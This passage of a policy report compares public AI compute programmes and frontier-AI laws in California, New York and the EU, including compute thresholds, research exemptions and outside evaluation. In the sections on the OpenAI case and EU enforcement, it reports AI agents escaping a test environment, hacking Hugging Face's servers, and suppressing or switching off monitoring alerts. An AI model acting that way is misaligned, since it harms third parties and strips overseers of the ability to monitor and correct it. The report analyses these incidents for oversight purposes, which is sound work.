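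The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California (UC), which could then accept private donations for it. The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform and staff to help people use it. That would make it less dependent on technology companies than NAIRR. SB 53 describes the purpose as AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but it reserves no machine time for safety research and no consortium seat for a safety researcher. The amount of safety work done would depend on the rules for choosing projects, which the consortium hasn't written.

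Under its last line, the CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, wrote on its website that the consortium had no members yet and that appointments had to wait for an appropriation. As of 7 August, the state's register of official reports listed the January deadline but no filed report (State of California, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*).

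The 2026-27 budget doesn't seem to have changed this. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) lists items as small as $200,000 but doesn't include CalCompute. The closest item in the California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* is $400,000 a year for the governor's business office to engage growing sectors such as AI and quantum technology. A small appropriation could still exist, since the analyst's list covers only discretionary General Fund spending, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026) amended parts of the budget on 1 September, after the list appeared.

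As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the consortium has been funded, has met or will deliver its report on time. If the money never came, the duty to report never took effect, so the agency isn't breaking the law by missing the deadline. At least one outside group has asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to pay it to write the report itself and deliver it to the state (*CalCompute framework report research funding*).

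California's community college system wants $21 million from the state next year for a more independent AI network, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). UC was considering something similar in November but had made no formal proposal. The model for these plans is TritonGPT, a chatbot that UC San Diego built with its supercomputing center. Colleges save money by running open-weight models such as Llama or DeepSeek instead of paying for each user of a commercial product.

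The hardware behind a campus chatbot has to support quick replies to students all day, while a safety experiment may need many chips at once and full control over the model's weights. With planning, universities could use some of the same machines for both. California State University has signed contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029. At $1.80 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 31 million GPU-hours, nearly four times the UK's entire 2026 open access call.

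### How reporting and computing came to share a bill

Wiener first combined a public computing cluster with rules for frontier developers in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill included the cluster, CalCompute, from the beginning, well before the bill's best-known academic critics spoke up, so CalCompute wasn't a concession to them. Including it let supporters present the bill as helping researchers as well as restraining companies.

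SB 1047 required much more of developers than SB 53 does. The law firm ZwillGen lists the parts that SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties calculated as a share of computing cost. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

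Wiener first brought back the less controversial parts of his earlier bill. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025), prepared for an Assembly committee in July 2025, lists the new bill's subjects as CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the transparency act was added by Assembly amendments on 5 September, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Public computing was therefore in the bill before the main reporting duties, but it has received no money.

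The final statute does not link CalCompute to the disclosure rules for developers, so an appropriation could start the cluster without affecting any disclosures. CalCompute's users get no access to developers' reports, the cluster is not assigned to check companies' claims, and developers pay nothing towards it.

### Would the law have harmed academic research?

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had called for a national research cloud, attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, so companies would release fewer open-weight models. She also objected to the bill's required "kill switch", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could turn off. Universities can't afford to train frontier models, so they would suffer most if open ones disappeared.

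Supporters of the bill replied, correctly, that its thresholds were far above any academic budget. But Li was mainly worried about academics losing access to models they download, which could happen even if academics were exempt, if the bill stopped companies from releasing those models. The text of the bills mostly settles whether the thresholds exempt academics, but the effect on model releases needs a separate test.

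| What a university might do | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | Duties above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Duties above 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tune another developer's frontier model | Duties from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost is above $10 million | Duties if the university's own computing reaches the 10^26 threshold |
| Download and test an open-weight model | None | None |
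| Run a computing cluster | Checks on customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, for clusters of at least 10^20 operations per second | None |

SB 1047's lower threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, is about 21 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The whole of Isambard-AI would take more than five months to supply that. A training run on the main model in Geodesic's study took about 10^21 operations, or one 30,000th of the threshold. The bill was therefore never realistically going to impose direct duties on academic researchers, at least at 2024 prices.

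The bill's text better supports the claim about open-weight models. Under SB 1047, a company that released a covered model would have remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned below those figures. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent those versions from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its use and withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Lawyers at a company like Meta might well have advised against releasing a model near the threshold.

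Li's point about the kill switch was weaker. In the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to models and copies that the developer controlled, so a university could have kept using a copy it had downloaded. The bill would also have had little effect on existing models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model in 2024, which is less than two-fifths of the threshold. The bill could still have reduced the supply of future open models.

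SB 1047 never took effect, so it's impossible to know how much that would have mattered. The loss would have been greatest for researchers who need the newest models, such as those testing whether a dangerous ability has appeared. Someone studying how fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour can often use an older or smaller model. CalCompute wouldn't have made up for the loss, because a cluster provides chips and Li's concern was about model weights.

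SB 53 removes most of the grounds for this objection. It imposes no shutdown duty and doesn't require a developer to control other people's copies of its models. A developer's framework must describe how it secures "unreleased" weights, which leaves the developer free to release them. A company that publishes a model's weights must file the same reports as one that sells access. California's colleges were still building services on open-weight models eleven months after the law took effect. But many of those models came from China or fell below the threshold, so this is weak evidence of what American companies would otherwise have released.

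SB 53 could still be read to cover a university that only fine-tunes an open model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, which suggests that only the person's own computing counts. But its definition of a frontier model adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning. On a hostile reading, a university that spent 700 GPU-hours fine-tuning an open model already above the 10^26 threshold would become a frontier developer. A court would probably reject that reading because it makes the words "the person has used" almost pointless. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the law.

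The revenue test protects universities less than it appears to. The University of California takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so if "person" includes a public university, UC would become a large frontier developer as soon as it crossed the compute threshold. The price of 70 million GPU-hours keeps UC below that threshold, but this protection will weaken as prices fall, and a very large CalCompute would weaken it faster.

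SB 53 also contains a small benefit for outside testers. Giving a third party a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can let an academic team examine an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

### What the disclosures have taught researchers

California has required safety frameworks and reports on new models for eleven months, but there seems to be little research on them. Published assessments mostly concern the statute, SB 53. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), hosted by Stanford Law School, scores it against ten principles for governing AI, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and finds only partial or vague agreement on a four-level scale. Its main criticism is that companies disclose their intentions, while the principles call for demonstrated ability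 and verified compliance.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Enforcement has to start with a news report, a tip from an employee or the attorney general's own suspicion.

The law's effect is also hard to separate from what companies were already doing. A system card, the document that many developers publish with a new model, satisfies the transparency duty if it contains the required information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If the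 leading companies would have published most of this information anyway, the law adds the most at companies that used to publish little.

Researchers could measure this by comparing each company's documents from 2025 and 2026, counting the new risk assessments, and checking whether the companies that had disclosed least changed most. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A study could check whether claims became more precise or vaguer once they carried a legal risk.

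The public documents are useful for oversight. Journalists, employees and the attorney general can compare a company's conduct with the promises fixed in its framework, and the 30-day rule exposes a company that quietly weakens them. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this public disclosure with the EU, where similar information goes to regulators. Safety researchers can also read the frameworks to find dangers that companies test poorly or leave out.

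To repeat a company's test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, a team needs the tasks, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules, along with a copy of the model or access to it. More GPU-hours wouldn't make up for a lack of these. SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. Some system cards contain much more, but companies include the extra detail voluntarily.

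Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' disclosures might be the most useful reports for researchers, but all are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but researchers aren't among the listed recipients. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

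### The OpenAI case

The best test of how much the state learns from these duties began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

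Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim is specific to AI, and the main press accounts of the suit don't mention SB 53. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

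It isn't clear that the attack was a reportable incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the most likely ground is deception of the developer. That ground may better fit OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Even this would be reportable only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report on either event.

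In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI disputes the accusation of secrecy. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

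If Bonta's account is right, the official who enforces SB 53 still lacked basic facts about incidents at a leading developer eleven months after the law took effect, despite subpoenas. The narrow definition of an incident is a likely reason, since many of the 80 may fall outside it. Researchers learned about the July attack from reports that OpenAI and outside evaluators chose to publish. A broader definition that included escapes from test environments and thefts of weights would help the state more than a larger fine. It would help researchers only if the state also published the technical lessons with the sensitive details removed.

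### New York's separate law and cluster

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 did.

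New York is stricter on a few points. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 expressly exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. That wording rules out direct duties on academics more clearly than a high threshold does, but it wouldn't have addressed Li's concern that companies would release fewer open models.

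The cluster, Empire AI, is older than the law. Hochul proposed it in January 2024, to be housed at the University at Buffalo and shared by the state's universities. The first members included Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. The original plan combined up to $275 million from the state with at least $125 million from the members and private donors, and later additions took the total above $500 million.

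Empire AI's first machine, Alpha, had on the order of 100 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s would take about 80 years to reach the RAISE Act's compute threshold. Later stages are much larger, but a university project on Empire AI is still very unlikely to fall under the Act by accident. The cluster's stated purpose is AI research for the public good, which includes safety research but doesn't prioritise it.

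Researchers were running jobs on Empire AI, New York's cluster, before the RAISE Act passed. California's AI safety law provides for CalCompute, but the cluster has not been built. Empire AI had a large state commitment, private donors and universities ready to run it from the start. California's universities have comparable expertise, and one of them runs NAIRR's new operations centre, so CalCompute most obviously lacks money.

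## The European Union: the AI Act threshold and public supercomputers

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. The EU also helps pay for some of the world's largest public supercomputers. A publicly funded training run is therefore more likely in Europe than in the United States to fall under rules written for frontier companies, and one Swiss model has already come fairly close to the EU threshold.

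### How a model crosses the threshold

The strictest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society that comes from a very capable model and can spread through the products built on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official page with the current text of the law, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its size and number of users.

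The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the two weeks will usually start before the threshold is crossed. In its notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

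The Commission must publish and maintain a list of these models, although it may withhold trade secrets. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. California's technology department can only recommend a new threshold to legislators. The EU can therefore respond faster than California to better algorithms or cheaper chips, if the Commission decides whether to raise or lower the threshold.

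### What the developer then has to do

The text of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models
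- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

The law doesn't say which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Until a formal European standard replaces the Code, companies may use it to show that they comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show the Commission that they have other adequate ways to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

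The Code gives signatories two to 15 days to make an initial report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. California's SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if somebody dies or is injured, so the Code covers more of the near misses that safety researchers want to know about.

But researchers can't read these reports. Article 55 makes the information confidential, as the Defense Production Act did for reports under the 2023 US order. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule.

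### The research exemption and its limits

The AI Act has two exemptions for research, according to the copy of the law published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. One covers models built and put into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The other covers any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The law's introductory text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that legislators wanted to respect the freedom of science, and it extends the second exemption to companies developing products.

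Most safety research fits easily within these exemptions. A team that trains a deceptive model and studies it in the laboratory has no duties as a developer. A team that downloads and tests another developer's model has none either, because testing a model doesn't put it on the market.

The main limit on the research exemption is the word "sole". A university that publishes a model for businesses and public offices probably can't claim that research is its only purpose. Companies also can't avoid the law just by keeping a model in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can apply to a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

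Researchers who modify an existing model become the legal providers of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose, which also covers whether it can generate language, images or video.

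The table converts these limits into GPU-hours on chips like those in Isambard-AI, at 40% utilisation.

| What a research group does | Limit in FLOP | GPU-hours | Duties above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and releases a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 70,000 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Trains and releases a very large one | 10^25 | 7 million | The same, plus the systemic-risk duties |
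| Modifies an ordinary model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | 23,000 | Basic duties, for the modification only |
| Modifies a systemic-risk model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | All systemic-risk duties |
| Modifies Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8.9 million | All systemic-risk duties |

The difference in the last column between the two kinds of modification comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modification that reached the limit would use more GPU-hours than the UK's entire 2026 open access call. The main runs in Geodesic's inoculation study each used about a thirtieth of the lowest limit. These rules are therefore very unlikely to burden ordinary fine-tuning research. They are also clearer than SB 53, which leaves some doubt about a university that fine-tunes a frontier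 model.

Training from scratch is different, because 70,000 GPU-hours is a fairly modest public award. A group that releases a model of that size has some obligations under the Act. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

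The Code of Practice gives outside researchers a larger role than any of the American laws do. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

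After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning it produces. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone and giving the company time to fix a problem before publishing it.

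These provisions address access to closed models, which public supercomputers can't provide. The developer usually runs a closed model on its own hardware, so an evaluator mostly needs permission, staff and time rather than GPU-hours. Public compute is more useful for related work, such as training an open-weight model to reproduce a failure seen in a closed one.

This arrangement is weak because the company keeps most of the control. It chooses the evaluators, decides how many are "adequate", and is the first to judge whether a new model is as safe as an old one. A company that wanted to avoid difficult critics could probably choose friendlier evaluators without openly breaking the Code. Refusing all evaluators would be harder to defend, because the Commission can ask for an explanation.

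### The Commission's power to test models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to a model through an ordinary programming interface, and to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's employees, and the Commission may order the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

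This is much stronger than the voluntary access that AISI and CAISI receive. A company that trains a model to behave well on a known test gains little if the evaluators can choose their tests in secret and look inside the model. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity, can rarely examine that activity in a leading closed model unless they work for its developer.

The Commission can bring academics into these evaluations by choosing them from a standing list after an open call, hiring them through ordinary procurement, or appointing members of its scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

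Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared staff, ownership or resources, and any contract with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude a researcher, but a group that depends on compute credits from OpenAI or Anthropic could have more trouble showing its independence than one that uses a public machine. Public research compute could therefore help regulators find qualified people without ties to the companies they examine.

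Appointed experts must protect confidential information, so they may be able to publish little of what they learn. They might still return to their universities with a better idea of which problems matter. The Commission could increase the scientific benefit by releasing its test methods and general findings after each evaluation.

### What enforcement has produced so far

The Commission had a year of informal contact with developers before its enforcement powers began. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and says they remain the first choice. If they fail, the Commission can request information, test a model, order changes, restrict or recall the model, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would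 be €600 million, far above California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

Through the informal contact, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission in late July, before they told the public, that their models had hacked outside organisations, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Formal requests followed within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents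 model providers, so he may have seen some of the requests. The AI Office may also have sent them on different days.

The questions on outside evaluations matter most for safety research. With complete answers, the Commission could compare which evaluators each company used, how much access they had and which models no outsider had tested. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety questions, and their answers are confidential. Publishing a table of the number of evaluators and the type of access for each model would reveal few secrets and show whether the Code is working.

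In September the Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

By mid-October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was describing the Commission's inquiries as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't necessarily mean the Commission has opened proceedings that could end in a fine, because the July regulation lets it demand information and even test a model before that step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission sent the two companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what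 the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents because the models were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both positions and notes that the official's broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

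The companies' argument is reasonable, because the Act exempts testing before release and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It would be odd if an exempt model became subject to all of the Act's duties because it escaped.

On the other side, Article 55 requires developers to manage risks that arise from a model's "development", which would mean little if the law didn't apply before release. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing either, but this helps less because that limit seems to be meant for planned trials, and the attack on Hugging Face's servers was unplanned.

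The Commission's case is probably strongest for a model that was already on the market in some version or that the company later released, and it is weakest for an internal prototype that customers never used. A court ruling for the companies would leave a serious gap, because developers keep their most capable models in-house for months, and outside researchers know least about them during that time.

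### Can the Commission check what companies tell it?

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, three policy groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop ways to verify claims about compute and test results. Ansari makes a similar criticism of compute thresholds.

The new powers address half of this problem. An evaluator with full access can repeat a safety test, but can't work out from a finished model exactly how much compute was used to train it. To find that out, the Commission needs training records or confirmation from a cloud provider. Heim and Koessler think this is possible without revealing a developer's methods.

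Staffing may be a more immediate limit. The policy group Pour Demain, one of the letter's sponsors, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The group campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral. But examining the weights of several frontier models at once takes many skilled people, and the companies being examined can pay them much more than the Office can.

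### Europe's public machines

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU and more than 30 countries, buys and runs supercomputers with European and national money. Its machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany. JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, the same type that Isambard-AI uses.

The EU is setting up AI Factories around these machines to combine computing time with data, training and technical support. EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. Under the plans published that year, up to five much larger "gigafactories" would follow, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Companies would pay for much of the construction, with support from a €20 billion European investment fund.

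The table uses the same assumptions as for Isambard-AI and treats a gigafactory's chips as no faster than an H100, although they would almost certainly be newer.

| Machine | Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 54 days | 18 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,750 | 27 days | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
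| One planned gigafactory | About 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A user with a whole gigafactory could cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A gigafactory would also come within about 1% of the size at which the 2023 US order required owners to report a cluster. No single user is likely to get a whole machine, but a user with a tenth of one could reach the threshold in a month. If the plans go ahead and the threshold does not change, the EU will subsidise training runs that the AI Act classes as a possible systemic risk.

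The EU can consistently fund public supercomputers and regulate the models trained on them, just as a government can pay for a laboratory and require safety equipment in it. But the bodies that award supercomputer time should ask applicants early how much compute they expect to use and who will handle the legal duties, because a university has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold.

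### Who gets the time

EuroHPC and the countries that host its machines divide the computing time roughly according to what each paid. EuroHPC allocates its share through calls for scientific projects, with separate routes for companies. When the AI Factories opened their industrial routes in 2025, a newcomer could get 5,000 GPU-hours, a more experienced company up to 50,000, and a large project more. The first two amounts are similar to the smaller British awards. Start-ups and small companies pay nothing for computing time used for research and innovation.

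Some of the largest published awards went to the four start-ups that won the Large AI Grand Challenge in 2024, which each received 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo. On Leonardo's older A100 chips, that allocation provides about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or about a tenth of the EU threshold.

| Company | Main purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Lingua Custodia, France | Language models for finance | Applied |
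| Multiverse Computing, Spain | Compressing language models | Other |
| Textgain, Belgium | Detecting hate speech | Applied |
| Tilde, Latvia | A model for smaller European languages | Other |

None of the four is safety research by the definition used for the American awards. Textgain comes closest, but it aims to detect harmful human speech rather than to make AI systems safer. The competition was for commercial language models, so this count can't be extended to EuroHPC's academic calls. EuroHPC publishes short descriptions of those projects too, but it groups them by scientific discipline, so finding the share for safety means classifying them one at a time. The EU could make this much easier by adding a field for safety research to its application form.

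The most promising public programme for AI safety is probably the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. It is meant to bring together computing power, data, researchers and funding without building a new laboratory. One part helps scientists in other fields use AI. The other supports research on AI itself, and the Commission has named "safe and secure" frontier AI as a particular aim.

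The Commission's plan for AI in science also set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, to improve scientists' access to computing, including time on the future gigafactories. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, and treating a euro as a dollar, that would buy about 330 million GPU-hours, some 40 times the UK's 2026 open access call. Even 5% of it would give safety researchers about 17 million GPU-hours, but they have to share the money with every science that uses AI, and a broad aim doesn't reserve any time for them, as NAIRR's first call showed.

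### Apertus, a public model near the threshold

Apertus, a family of language models from Switzerland, is the clearest example of what a public machine can now do. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The models were trained on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. Anyone can download the weights, and the team also published its training code and data preparation methods.

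The larger model has about 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or 63% of the EU threshold. The formula leaves out part of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which would add several percent for a model of this design. Even if the true figure were 30% higher, the margin of error that the Commission accepts, it would be 8.2 × 10^24. Apertus is therefore below the threshold on any reasonable count.

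At 40% utilisation the run would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, worth some $8 million at Heim and Koessler's price. That is three times the largest award in the UK's 2026 call. The Swiss team could do it because a national centre committed a large part of its machine to one project, which few public schemes would allow.

A successor to Apertus wouldn't have to be much bigger to cross 10^25 FLOP. A model of about 111 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data would reach it, as would a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 24 trillion tokens. Switzerland is outside the EU and had no compute threshold of its own when Apertus was released, but the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The research exemption probably wouldn't help, because the developers also intend Apertus for companies and public bodies.

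If the team released such a successor in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, and carry out the four systemic-risk duties. It would also lose the concessions for open-source models. Outside evaluation would be easy, since anyone could download the weights. Under the Code, the team would have to protect the weights from theft only until they were public. Incident reporting would be the hardest duty, because the universities couldn't see what most users were doing with their copies.

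The team could also try to rebut the presumption. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP would be far behind the leading commercial models of 2026, and the Commission might accept that it adds little to the risk. But the team would have to prove this with evaluations, so it would still need people who can test for dangerous capabilities. A public computing centre that supports runs of this size could employ a few such people and share them among its projects.

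Public training also makes it easier for the regulator to check how much compute a project used, because the computing centre keeps its own record of how many chips the project reserved and for how long. Multiplying these chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the project's compute on that machine that doesn't depend on what the developer reports.

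## Shared computing services built for safety research

On most public supercomputers, safety projects compete for time with research on fusion, lakes and cancer. Two smaller American services exist specifically for people who study AI models. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) with federal money. NDIF hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers remotely examine and change what happens inside them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gives approved safety researchers free time on its own cluster.

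### How an NDIF request works

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Interpretability researchers read the activations, or change some of them and watch how the output changes. They can't do this through an ordinary commercial service, which takes in text and returns text. The NSF-supported National Research Platform runs open-weight models for researchers at no charge, but according to UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*, it uses the same kind of interface as OpenAI. Researchers can test a model's behavior through that interface, but they can't examine the activations that produce it.

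Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as an example. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher turns up three neurons in a middle layer. The model then reverses its meaning and produces, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth". On NDIF, the experiment takes six steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python with a free library called NNsight, which downloads an outline of the model without its weights.
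2. NNsight doesn't run the instructions immediately. It records them as an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and the points in the model where each one reads or changes a value.
3. NNsight sends the graph as a text file to NDIF's server, which passes it to GPUs that already hold the model.
4. If the model is very large, NDIF has split it across many GPUs. Each GPU gets the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters.
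5. The model processes the prompt. At the chosen layer, the server replaces the activations of the three neurons with the researcher's values, and the later layers continue from there.
6. The server collects the results, and the researcher's computer downloads only the values that the researcher asked to save.

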